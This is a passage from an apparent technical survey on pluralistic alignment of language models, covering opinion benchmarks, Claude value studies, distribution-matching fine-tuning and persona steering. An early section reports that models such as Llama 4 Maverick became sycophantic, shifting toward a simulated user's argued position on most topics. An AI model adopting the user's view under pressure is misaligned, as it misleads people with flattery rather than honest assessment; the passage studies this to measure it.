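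Judges do better when the answers differ clearly. The GPT-4o judge that Zhang and colleagues used to classify answers by value was 80% to 91% accurate across five languages and two value dimensions. They measured this on hand-picked answers that leaned toward a particular value, so the judge may be less accurate on ordinary chatbot answers.

### When the user takes a side

Most of these benchmarks ask neutral questions, but real users often argue. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested models on 38 topics, both by asking for their opinion and by having a simulated user argue a position. Llama 4 Maverick was sycophantic on 34% of topics when asked directly and on 95% in a debate, and nearly every other model also became much more sycophantic. PluralEval found a related effect when it asked GPT-4.1 which of two opinions had more votes on Reddit. The model's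 accuracy fell from 77% to 71% when the prompt included the user's own belief. A model that scores well on coverage with neutral questions may therefore not do as well with users who are committed to a position.

VAL-Bench (2025) measures whether a model keeps the same stance when paired prompts frame a public debate from opposite sides. This detects a model that agrees with whoever is asking. But a model that always defends one view can be perfectly consistent, so VAL-Bench can complement a coverage test but not replace it.

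### Answering as a community

A tool for one community needs steerable pluralism instead of coverage. *CommunityBench* tests for it with 12,149 items from 6,919 Reddit communities. Each item comes with a profile of the community, which GPT-4o wrote from its popular posts and comments. There are four tasks:

- choosing the comment that the community liked best, usually from four
- predicting how support is divided among the comments
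- writing a reply that fits the community
- identifying which community produced a given pattern of votes

Estimating how support is divided takes some guesswork, because Reddit publishes only a comment's net score. Ten votes for and five against give the same score as 100 for and 95 against. The researchers infer the hidden counts from the net score and the share of positive votes on the whole post, then smooth the result to avoid extreme values for comments with few votes. They divide each comment's estimated positive votes by the total for all the options. The results are shares of votes, not of people, because one user can vote for several comments. Comments posted early also have more time to collect votes.

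The results for 17 models from 2024 and 2025 were modest. The best at choosing the favorite comment, DeepSeek V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. The table shows four of the 17 models. The divergence is Jensen-Shannon, where lower is better.

| Model | Chose the favorite | Divergence of predicted shares | Favorite had the largest predicted share | Identified the community |
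|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 40.3% | 0.136 | 33.5% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 0.131 | 32.3% | 84.3% |
| Grok 4 | 37.3% | 0.114 | 34.5% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31.5% | 0.113 | 9.6% | 29.2% |

DeepSeek R1 has the lowest divergence of the 17 models, but it gave the largest share to the right comment less than 10% of the time. This is likely because it predicted nearly even shares, which can score well here as they can on surveys.

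R1 also got by far the highest rating for writing replies. GPT-4o, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged pairs of replies by majority vote. Since R1 was among the worst at recognizing communities from their votes, the judges may have rewarded good writing more than fit with the community. Ratings from community members would show whether they did.

Accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers. Giving models a community's raw conversations instead of a summary improved their results, so part of the problem seems to be missing information.

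### Measuring values in real conversations

All of these tests use questions that researchers chose. Anthropic has instead studied what its Claude models say to real users. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) identified 3,307 values in hundreds of thousands of conversations with Claude. It counted as a value any normative consideration that a response states or demonstrates.

The follow-up, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026), grouped these into 339 broader values. Claude then labeled each value as present or absent in 309,815 conversations about subjective tasks, divided equally among three models and 20 languages. After controlling for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, the researchers looked for values that tended to appear together. They found four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigor, depth versus brevity,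 and candor versus execution.

Opus 4.7 was the most cautious of the three models and Sonnet 4.6 the most deferential, with 0.38 standard deviations between them. If positions on the axis are normally distributed, a random Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, so the difference is real but hard to notice in one exchange. Across languages, Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality.

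The method can detect differences that no one thought to ask about, but the four axes explain only 15% of the variation that remains after the controls. The Decoder, a news site, points out that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the labeling, so a model from the same family judged the responses, and that Anthropic could not fully rule out language bias in the labels. If the labeler detects warmth more readily in Hindi than in Russian, part of the difference the study reports in Claude's behavior would come from the labeling.

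The study also has no reference population. It shows that Claude is warmer in Hindi, but not whether Hindi speakers want that, which Anthropic lists as an open question. Measuring pluralism this way would require asking speakers of each language which responses they prefer.

### Names and wording mistaken for culture

A Chinese story that mentions an abacus and a Grandma Li may seem culturally grounded even if its plot would be the same in any language. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such details contribute. They collected 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese, including stories and news reports about people in 18 occupations. An AI pipeline extracted cultural markers, such as foods, festivals, places and personal names, and rated each one's relevance to the three language contexts from 1 to 7.

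The markers in every language were rated most relevant to that language's context, by 2.4 to 4.8 points. An evaluator could easily conclude from these ratings that the models understand each culture. Feng and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict which language a marker came from, and removed clues one at a time.

| Version of the marker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 99.1% |
| Translated into English | 72.1% |
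| Translated, with names masked | 55.8% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% |

Much of what distinguished the three languages was therefore wording and names. Accuracy after masking is well above chance, so some difference in content remains. Masking can also remove real cultural content, such as the name of a festival. The test shows how much a result depends on surface details, but it can't measure how much of a story is authentic. It also covers only the 6.6% of stories and reports that contained a marker.

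Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the relevance ratings, which were within two points of human ratings only 64% of the time on a seven-point scale. Agreement was much higher on a factual matter, the gender of the main character, at 82% to 91% depending on the language. Feng and colleagues conclude that the right evaluator depends on what is being measured. They recommend that people define the categories and calibrate the LLM judge before it scores texts at scale, and that researchers report how often people agree with one another as well as how often the judge agrees with them. For an answer about car-free streets, an LLM judge could reliably record whether the text mentions disabled drivers, but disabled drivers should assess whether it represents their view, at least on a sample large enough to show how often the judge is wrong.

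## Fine-tuning on the distribution of survey answers

Post-trained models tend to give a narrower range of answers than the public does. The most direct remedy is to train them on the public's answers. A developer takes survey questions with known results and adjusts the model's weights until the model picks each option about as often as the respondents did.

### A loss that is lowest at the human shares

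For one question, let p(i) be the share of people who chose option i, and q(i) the probability that the model gives to that option. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

loss = −Σ p(i) ln q(i), summed over the options

Suppose 60% of residents want to close the city center to cars and 40% don't, while the model gives these answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is −0.6 ln 0.9 − 0.4 ln 0.1 = 0.063 + 0.921 = 0.984. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, because the model gives the opponents' answer too low a probability. If the model matched the residents, the loss would be −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673.

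No other probabilities bring it lower. The loss at q minus the loss at p is Σ p(i) ln(p(i)/q(i)), which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(p, q). Since ln u is never greater than u − 1,

−KL(p, q) = Σ p(i) ln(q(i)/p(i)) ≤ Σ p(i) (q(i)/p(i) − 1) = Σ q(i) − Σ p(i) = 0

The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. In the example it is 0.984 − 0.673 = 0.311. The human shares don't change during training, so minimizing the cross-entropy is equivalent to minimizing the divergence, and papers use both names for the objective.

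The loss for a reward model has almost the same form, and for a 60/40 split it is also lowest when the predicted probability is 0.6. Fine-tuning on survey answers trains the model to output that probability directly, whereas in a reward model it only sets the gap between two rewards, which RLHF then exaggerates.

Training only on each question's most common answer loses this property. The human shares in the formula become (1, 0), and the loss keeps falling until the model's probabilities are (1, 0) too. In the example, the total variation distance from the residents would grow from 0.3 to 0.4. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, compared the alternatives on Llama 2 7B, using Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA questions:

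| Training | Distance |
|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 0.173 |
| Most common answer | 0.163 |
| 100 copies of each question, with answers in proportion | 0.107 |
| Full shares | 0.106 |

The copies work because the losses on 60 examples of one answer and 40 of the other add up to a hundred times the loss above. A developer who has individual responses can therefore use ordinary supervised fine-tuning, though this takes more computation. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for 12 models trained to draw random numbers from a stated distribution. Training on sampled numbers normally involved about ten times as many updates as training on the full distribution, but the two methods were statistically indistinguishable when the number of updates was equal.

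### Countries and subgroups

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven open models on national results from the World Values Survey. Each prompt named a country and gave a question with its options. The training data covered 150 questions in 46 countries. The tests used about 60 new questions and two sets of new countries, eight in Africa and eleven with a medium GDP. As a control, the researchers also replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one. These are the Wasserstein distances for Llama 3 8B Instruct:

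| Test | Prompt only | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, random country in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, training questions | 0.139 | 0.060 | 0.077 |
| Medium-GDP countries, training questions | 0.145 | 0.053 | 0.073 |
| Training countries, new questions | 0.130 | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.141 | 0.067 | 0.071 |

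Fine-tuning roughly halves the distance on average, and the models also improved on a Pew survey that they had not trained on. But the last column suggests that most of the gain depends little on which country the prompt names. With a random country in the prompt, the average distance still falls from 0.136 to 0.076, which is 87% of the improvement. On new questions, naming the right country lowers the distance by only 0.002 to 0.004. This is partly expected because national averages lie close together, so the wrong country's answers are often nearly right. Still, Cao and colleagues found that all their models' predictions varied less between countries than the real answers do, and they advise against using such models to simulate surveys today.

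Option order mattered about as much as the country. Shuffling the options lowered the same model's average similarity to the human answers from 0.823 to 0.782, where 1 is a perfect match, and replacing the country with a random one lowered it to 0.786. Cao and colleagues consider the effect of shuffling small. It is small compared with the gain from training, but not for a developer who wants the model to distinguish Kenya from Morocco.

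Suh and colleagues studied one country and used far more questions. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and the answers of 22 groups defined by region, education, gender, race, income, politics or religion. They trained four base models with LoRA and tested them on about 500 OpinionQA questions, from other rounds of the same panel, and 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

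| Average Wasserstein distance | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| OpinionQA, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| General Social Survey, best prompt | 0.206 | 0.194 | 0.175 | 0.160 |
| General Social Survey, fine-tuned | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.115 | 0.096 |

Prompting Llama 2 7B was barely better than giving every option equal probability, which scores 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the General Social Survey. By repeatedly resampling the respondents, Suh and colleagues estimated that the best achievable score is about 0.03. It is above 0 because another sample from the same population would give slightly different results. Even the 70-billion-parameter model's score is three times the best achievable one.

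Fine-tuning also improved predictions for groups left out of the training data. None of the 22 training groups was defined by age, yet the smallest model's distance fell from 0.185 to 0.096 for people under 30 and from 0.195 to 0.115 for those 65 and over. To check that the model was using the group in the prompt, the researchers compared its answers for one education level with real people's answers at every other level. The mismatch grew with the difference in education, as it does between real groups. The model did not show this pattern before fine-tuning. This is better evidence of sensitivity to groups than Cao and colleagues found for countries, perhaps because SubPOP has over 20 times as many questions.

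More data would improve the results, but slowly. Fine-tuning on a quarter of SubPOP gave 72% to 78% of the improvement from the full dataset. Extending the trend, the researchers estimate that 25 times more data would bring Mistral 7B to 0.07.

Both studies suggest that the narrowing caused by preference training is largely reversible, at least for multiple-choice answers. Before fine-tuning, the chat version of Llama 2 7B was much further from OpinionQA's respondents than the base model was, at 0.308. Fine-tuning reduced the distance to 0.109, close to the 0.106 that the base model reached. On the General Social Survey, the chat version remained further away after fine-tuning, at 0.148 against 0.121. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the post-trained version of Llama 3 8B matched respondents less closely than its base model before fine-tuning and slightly more closely afterwards.

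### When temperature or prompting is enough

Temperature scaling needs only the model's option probabilities and a few questions with known answers, while fine-tuning needs access to the weights and many such questions. A developer divides the model's raw scores by a temperature T, which makes each option's probability proportional to q(i)^(1/T). Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. In the car-free example, a temperature of 5.4 reduces the model's odds from 9 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, which matches the residents' 60/40 split.

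The same temperature would make the model's answers to some other questions less accurate. If 90% of residents want more benches and the model already gives that answer 90% of the time, a temperature of 5.4 changes the model's split to 60/40. If the model gives a higher probability to the option that most residents reject, flattening can at best make the two options equally likely, because it never changes their order.

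In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Nelson Jo measured how much adjusting the temperature helps. Jo fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a very small model, on 70% of the 1,506 questions in OpinionQA, used 15% to choose the best version, and tested that version on the rest.

| Method | Mean Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
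| A separate temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned, training questions | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, test questions | 0.13 |

Choosing a separate temperature for each question requires knowing how people answered it, so 0.11 is only a benchmark for what flattening could achieve with perfect information. The fine-tuned model came close to 0.11 without that information. But a single temperature achieved more than half of the fine-tuned model's gain, which means much of the original error was overconfidence. Temperature is a reasonable first step when a model ranks the options correctly but is too sure of the top one. It has to be fitted to each model. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found that larger models needed higher temperatures to match people's answers, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that base models are fairly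 well calibrated until reinforcement learning disturbs their calibration.

A developer without access to option probabilities can ask the model to state percentages and then correct them. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, did this for 15 models and 92 questions from three surveys, using both stated percentages and counts of repeated answers. Without changing the models' weights, they fitted a regression that predicts each human share from the model's share, then rescaled the results to add up to 100%. The correction added an average of 16.3 points on a similarity scale from 0 to 100. Between one and ten questions with known answers were usually enough to fit the regression. Adding a demographic group to the prompt did not reliably help.

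The average hides uneven effects. These are the scores for stated percentages in four of the world regions, averaged over five models:

| Region | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Africa | 74.4 | 85.9 |
| South America | 73.3 | 83.9 |
| Northern Europe | 86.2 | 84.1 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 85.6 | 82.6 |

Scores rose for regions that the models had described badly and fell for some that they had described well. For Llama 3.2 90B, the score for Australia and New Zealand fell from 94.7 to 83.5. About two-thirds of Southern Africa's gain comes from one weak model, OLMo 2 7B. Each region has only a handful of test questions, so few of these differences are statistically significant.

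The losses make sense, because a single regression for all groups pulls every answer toward a typical distribution. Claude 3.5, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral Large started with different scores on the World Values Survey, but after correction all three scored 82.2 for people on high incomes, 80.2 for middle incomes and 82.4 for low incomes. This suggests that the regression returned nearly the same percentages there regardless of its input, which would also explain why so few examples were enough.

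With a strong model, stated percentages may need no correction. Claude 3.5 scored 91.7 on OpinionQA questions both before and after correction. For an analyst who wants to estimate opinion, asking a capable model for percentages and checking a few against known results is probably enough. None of the fine-tuning studies described here compares its small open models with the stated percentages of a 2026 frontier model, so it isn't clear that fine-tuning would still give more accurate estimates.

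Prompting is not enough when the model's own answers have to vary as people's do. *Speak vs. Know* told three open models to answer for particular countries. On 37% of World Values Survey questions, the option to which the model gave the highest stated percentage was not the one it would actually choose. The paper therefore combines the stated percentages with the probabilities the model assigns to the options, using a weighted average. Across six models and three datasets, this average agreed with the model's choice 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the stated percentages alone. However, it matched people's answers less closely, with the total variation distance rising from 0.288 to 0.338. A simulation can draw answers from the average, but a user who asks the model directly still gets the same answer as before.

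### Other topics and side effects

Jo sorted additional Pew questions into eight topics, trained a model on each one and tested it on the others. Nearly every combination brought the model's answers closer to the public's. The largest gains included those from politics to trust in institutions, from COVID-19 to trust, and from technology to the culture around it. Jo concludes that transfer depends on how related the topics are. That may explain the largest gains, but a simpler possible explanation for the near-universal improvement is that training on any topic teaches a model to be less confident about option letters. The earlier result with a single temperature showed how much lower confidence alone improves the match. Comparing each trained model with a temperature-scaled one on the same topic would separate the two effects.

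Training on OpinionQA also made the model worse at MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on almost all the subjects shown. Jo suspects that learning to spread probability over answer letters made it less decisive on questions with one right answer. Baldelli and colleagues similarly report that some of their models got worse at arithmetic.

Jo also trained a model on short free-text answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where 100 people respond to prompts such as "name something people read". This model improved on MMLU but became worse at creative writing. It left about one in three stories unfinished and wrote jokes without a punchline, such as "Why did the scarecrow win an award?" It had learned to stop after a few words because every answer in its training data was short.

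The OpinionQA model kept its ability to write, but Jo asked it for its thoughts on the death penalty and universal healthcare, 100 times each, and saw no discernible difference from the original model. A more basic limit, then, is that a model can match the public on lettered options and still write the same essays as before. The test was small and qualitative, but the result fits Cao and colleagues' warning that their models are suitable only for predicting survey results.

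### From options to written answers

Group Distributional Preference Optimization, or GDPO, connects the two by having the model choose a position before it writes. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *No Preference Left Behind*, call the position a belief and give each one its own token. On the car-free question, the model would first produce a token for "in favor" or "against", then a response that argues for it. The probability of a response y to a prompt x becomes

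P(y | x) = Σ P(b | x) × P(y | b, x), summed over the beliefs b

The loss has a part for each factor. The first is mainly the distribution-matching loss from above, applied to the belief token, so that the model outputs "in favor" 60% of the time. The second is the DPO loss with the belief included in the prompt. Ordinary DPO trains on 60 pairs that prefer the response in favor and 40 that prefer the opposite, which push the same probabilities in opposite directions. Under GDPO, the 60 pairs apply only after the token "in favor" and the 40 only after "against", so they don't conflict.

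Yao and colleagues tested this on dialogues that GPT-3.5 wrote from GlobalOpinionQA questions. They used separate models for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance between the beliefs chosen by Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and each country's survey answers.

| Training | United States | Pakistan | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
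| DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| GDPO | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.087 |

DPO nearly tripled the distance that remained after supervised fine-tuning, as the algebra of preference training predicts, and GDPO cut it by a third or more. But GPT-4o judged that only 57% to 59% of the GDPO models' written responses expressed the belief chosen for them. Although this beat the other two methods, the opinions users would read could differ a good deal from the well-matched tokens. GDPO also needs a separate model for each group and training data that states people's beliefs. The researchers suggest inferring missing beliefs with software that detects a text's stance.

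*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) avoids both requirements by training on varied data. Its collection has over 90 tasks from more than 40 sources, including survey answers, ratings, poems and random draws. Each training example starts with a description of the task, followed by outputs from one source in random order, such as one person's answers to several questions. The model learns to predict each output in turn, and only these outputs count toward the loss. It has only the description to predict the first output from, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the outputs that fit, in proportion to how likely each one is. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones to infer what this source tends to produce. The training data can be individual answers drawn from a population, so no one has to supply percentages.

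The researchers trained base models from three families, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and compared them with the developers' own base and instruction-tuned versions. These are averages over the three families, where the divergence is the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance:

| | Spectrum Tuning | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence on seven held-out datasets | 0.069 | 0.083 | 0.228 |
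| Distinct valid outputs per 100, from a description alone | 36.7 | 5.8 | 11.7 |

The advantage over the instruction-tuned models comes mainly from the training, not from starting with a base model. Instruction-tuned versions given the same training also had a divergence of 0.069 and produced nearly as many distinct valid outputs (33.4). Against base models, Spectrum Tuning matched the target distribution better in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. Its clearer benefit is that it makes models follow the description. Given only a question and instructions, base models put about half of their probability on valid answers, while the tuned models put over 90% on them.

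These models are not finished chatbots, since they do worse than instruction-tuned models on standard tests of ability and often ignore precise requests, such as a limit of five words. Sorensen and colleagues raise the possibility that giving the single best chat answer and covering a distribution of answers are fundamentally in tension. If so, a developer would need a different model for each. A city could then use the tuned model to simulate residents' answers to a draft questionnaire, and an ordinary chatbot to answer their questions.

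## Fine-tuning a model to follow a named group or value profile

Training a model on one population's answers gives it one set of views. A city that wants to know how older residents or shop owners would answer a question needs a model that takes the group as an input and answers accordingly. This ability is called steerable pluralism. The easiest way to attempt it involves no training.

### The persona prompt and how to test it

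A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a person with stated attributes. These prompts have no standard wording. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common types, which combine three ways of assigning the role ("You are a...", "Think of a..." or an interview transcript) with three ways of conveying the attributes (a description such as "a Hispanic woman", a list of fields, or only a name such as Ms. Garcia). The wording can change the results, so a training method should have to beat the best of several prompts.

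A persona that changes the model's answer has not necessarily improved it. Suppose a share h of the group chooses some option, and the model chooses it with probability m₀ without the persona and m₁ with it. Two quantities then need separate measurement:

movement = |m₁ − m₀|

gain = |m₀ − h| − |m₁ − h|

The gain is positive only if the persona brings the model closer to the group. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) simulated Korean citizens. On one of its questions, about climate technology, 51% of real survey respondents chose option A.

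| Prompt | Model choosing A | Movement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 100% | | |
| "Korean citizen" | 100% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Demographics only | 76% | 24 points | 24 points |
| Full persona | 12% | 88 points | 10 points |

The full persona moved the answers most, but they overshot the public's position by 39 points. A researcher who checked only how far the answers moved would have picked the worse of the two detailed prompts. Over the four questions in this comparison, the average distance from the survey was 47 points with no persona, 22 with demographics only and 25 with the full persona, so the extra detail did not help.

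*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) applies the same test to 23 models that rate texts on a five-point scale. It compares each model's ratings with a group's real ratings, once with the group's profile in the prompt and once without it, and keeps the rest of the wording identical. A second control is to name the wrong group, as Cao and colleagues did with random countries, to see how much of the gain depends on the name.

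### One model that reads a demographic profile

The simplest method is to train the model to give a group's survey answer when the prompt describes that group. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with the World Values Survey answers of 2,012 people in Singapore.

1. They divided respondents by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, and by pairs of these attributes, and kept 98 subgroups with enough respondents.
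2. For each of 214 questions, they took a subgroup's most common answer as the target, provided at least 30 of its members had answered.
3. They used LoRA to fine-tune seven small open models to give that answer after a prompt such as "You are a typical Singaporean who is [Chinese, Buddhist]".
4. They tested the models on pairs of attributes that the training data did not contain.

The training data covered each attribute alone and in combination with sex. For example, it included Malays and people aged 55 to 64, but not Malays aged 55 to 64. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy on these new combinations from 45.0% to 62.4%, compared with 57.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. Sailor2-8B, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, rose from last place (35.6%) to first (72.0%).

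The models were tested on new subgroups, but all 214 questions had appeared in training. On 49 of them, every subgroup had the same most common answer. A model that memorized Singapore's usual answer to each question and ignored the persona would get those 49 right, and many of the others too. Some of the 17-point gain is therefore probably unrelated to combining attributes, and naming the wrong subgroup in the prompt would show how much. The gain also hardly carried over to free-text answers, where an LLM judge preferred the values in the models' answers to those in GPT-4.1's only 2.2 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning.

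Tan and colleagues also measured fairness between subgroups. They report that training narrowed the gap in accuracy but widened the gap in error size, which is the distance from the right answer as a fraction of the scale. They calculate each gap by dividing the difference between the best and worst subgroups by the larger of the two figures. Using this ratio matters for their results on 13 subgroups defined by age and ethnicity, averaged over the seven models.

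| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, best and worst subgroup | 48.9% and 38.1% | 67.7% and 55.2% |
| Difference | 10.8 points | 12.5 points |
| Difference ÷ larger figure | 22% | 18% |
| Error, worst and best subgroup | 0.313 and 0.232 | 0.215 and 0.145 |
| Difference | 0.081 | 0.070 |
| Difference ÷ larger figure | 26% | 33% |

Measured as plain differences, the accuracy gap for these subgroups widened and the error gap narrowed, which reverses both conclusions. An evaluator should publish the figures for each subgroup, since either summary can make the same training look fair or unfair. Malays aged 55 to 64 did badly however the gaps are summarized. They gained the least accuracy of the 13 subgroups and ended with the worst results on both measures, even though the training data gave every subgroup equal weight.

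*DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses much more detailed profiles, with 11 attributes that include income, occupation, marital status and language. Its training data has 56,152 answers to 16 World Values Survey questions from ten countries. The model reasons about how the profile relates to the question, weighs the options, and then picks one. Reinforcement learning with GRPO rewards the model only for picking the exact answer given in the survey.

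After training, Qwen3-8B was right 48.6% of the time on profiles it had not seen. GPT-4o, a far larger model, scored 48.5% without this training. The method also improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 5.3% in eight countries absent from the training data. Asking a smaller model to reason in this way without training it lowered its accuracy slightly, from 44.3% to 43.5%, so the reasoning steps alone do not explain the improvement.

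Zhu and colleagues say they train on profiles with a "high consensus". They discard an answer if people with identical profiles disagree on the question, which they detect with Shannon entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of people giving each answer. The entropy is zero when everyone gives the same answer, including when a profile has only one member. About two-thirds of the samples have a profile that nobody else shares, so most of the "consensus" is one person's opinion. The filter still raised the smaller model's accuracy to 47.9%, from 46.5% when using majority answers. The test on new profiles drew on the same filtered data, so it leaves out cases where people with the same profile visibly disagree. Even so, accuracy was much lower on questions that divided people more (r = −0.857).

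To check for stereotyping, Zhu and colleagues swapped high and low income in 5,446 profiles and changed nothing else. After training, the swap changed the model's answers on subjects such as religion and trust less often than before. This may mean that the model no longer relied too heavily on income, but a model that relied less on the whole profile would produce the same result.

### A separate model for each country or community

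A developer can instead keep one adapted model per group and choose between them. *PLURAL* does this for countries. It starts from the joint World Values Survey and European Values Study data, but trains on advice rather than survey answer options.

1. The researchers kept 41 of 59 groups of questions, those about what people ought to do, and sampled 100 representative respondents in each of 20 countries.
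2. For each respondent and group of questions, a language model read the person's background and answers and wrote five everyday dilemmas. Each came with one response that fits the person's answers and one that does not.
3. A second prompt expanded the responses to the length of a normal chatbot reply.
4. DPO trained a LoRA correction for each test country on that country's data alone.

One dilemma, based on a Brazilian woman in her fifties, is whether to join an unofficial strike at a dangerous factory. The preferred response advises her to report the hazards through official channels, and the rejected one encourages the strike. The paper reports roughly 500,000 such triplets in the dataset, but 100 people, 41 groups of questions and five dilemmas make at most 20,500 per country, or 410,000 across 20 countries.

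The test used a different source, GLOBE, a study of managers in 62 societies that scores each society on nine cultural dimensions, such as assertiveness. An LLM judge scored the models' answers to 900 new dilemmas on the same dimensions, from 1 to 7. For India, training reduced Llama 3.1 8B's average error by 27.7%, from 1.304 to 0.943. The smallest reduction among the five countries tested was 15.7%, for Japan. Telling the untrained model the user's country cut the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%, but this baseline is weak because the prompt did not ask the model to answer as someone from that country. Training on synthetic personas that were not based on survey answers cut India's error by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for an equal amount of *PLURAL*'s data, so the real survey answers add something the generating models do not supply on their own. Training reduced the error of two Qwen models, tested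 only on Brazil, by 6% to 7%.

The five adapted models are very similar to one another. They are 0.089 apart on average, which is 18% of the average distance between the real country profiles (0.494). This limits how much of the improvement can be specific to a country. By the triangle inequality, replacing India's model with another country's can change the error for India by no more than the distance between the two models. If that distance is about average, at least 0.27 of India's 0.36 improvement would remain. Training therefore seems to have mostly moved the model away from its default in a direction that suits all five countries. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses kept more of the differences between countries, up to 30%, which suggests that DPO causes some of the compression.

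In blind comparisons, 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan chose which of two responses was more typical of values in their country. They picked the adapted model's response over the original's 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result was not statistically significant. Against models trained on Community Alignment, the human preference dataset, they picked the adapted model's response 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil, where the result was again not significant. The researchers used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so evaluators would probably favor the adapted model less often on ordinary questions.

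*Modular Pluralism* (2024) leaves the main model unchanged and trains small models on texts from different communities. To answer from one perspective, the main model picks the most relevant community model and bases its final answer on that model's response. To give an overview, it summarizes the responses of all the community models. To produce a distribution over answer options, the system takes a weighted average of the community models' probabilities, with a weight for each community. This method suits a main model whose weights are private, and a developer can add a community without retraining the other models. Every question also has to go through the small models, but the paper argues that several models with 7 billion parameters add little computation to a main model with hundreds of billions.

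Later tests in healthcare were unfavorable. Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *VITAL*, gave eight main models situations such as refusing a vaccination and measured what percentage of the relevant values each response covered. These are averages over the post-trained versions of the eight:

| Method | Values covered |
|---|---|
| Main model with instructions to be pluralistic | 30.5% |
| Main model alone | 26.1% |
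| Main model with one community model | 22.8% |
| Modular Pluralism | 20.1% |

The instructions beat Modular Pluralism for all eight models, though among versions without post-training there were two exceptions, Llama 3 8B and ChatGPT. Modular Pluralism also did badly at answering from a stated perspective but was more competitive at matching distributions. Shetty and colleagues used the original community models, which had not been trained on health. When asked about donating one's only kidney, the system recommended professional advice and left out the religious and cultural objections that appeared in answers to the simple prompt. A city might get better answers about car-free streets by using a model trained on disability organizations' writing, but the test shows that a module on the wrong subject can make answers worse than having no module.

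### Learning a group from a few answers

Training a model for each group is impractical if there are hundreds of groups or little is known about each one. Group Preference Optimization, or GPO, trains a small additional network to work out a group's preferences from examples. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, train it as follows:

1. The language model turns each question and possible answer into a list of numbers, x. The share of a group that chose the answer is y.
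2. The network receives m of a training group's (x, y) pairs, along with the other x's whose y's are hidden.
3. It predicts the hidden shares, and training adjusts its weights to make the real ones more probable.
4. The process repeats with other groups and other values of m.

In symbols, training maximizes the average of

Σ ln p(yᵢ | the m known pairs, xᵢ), summed over the hidden answers i

Since the group keeps changing, the network has to learn how known answers help predict unknown ones instead of memorizing one group's opinions. For example, a group worried about climate change probably favors stricter rules on cars. For a new group, a developer supplies 15 or 20 examples and doesn't change any weights.

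For groups left out of training, GPO matched real opinion 7.1% better than the next best method on OpinionQA and 8.4% better on GlobalOpinionQA. One of the alternatives, fine-tuning the language model itself to learn from examples, took about 4.7 times as long to train. These results are now dated. Putting a group's answers in the prompt made the 2023 models worse than their default, but nearly all the models that Meister and colleagues tested in 2024 improved when given such examples. GPO also only scores options, and Zhao and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions. Changing what a chatbot writes would take a further step, such as using those scores to choose among several drafts.

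Coherence maximization can produce the examples without asking anyone. Mahbub and colleagues start with random answers for, say, Turkey, and have a base model score how well each answer follows from all the others:

coherence = Σ ln P(answer i | question i, all the other questions and answers)

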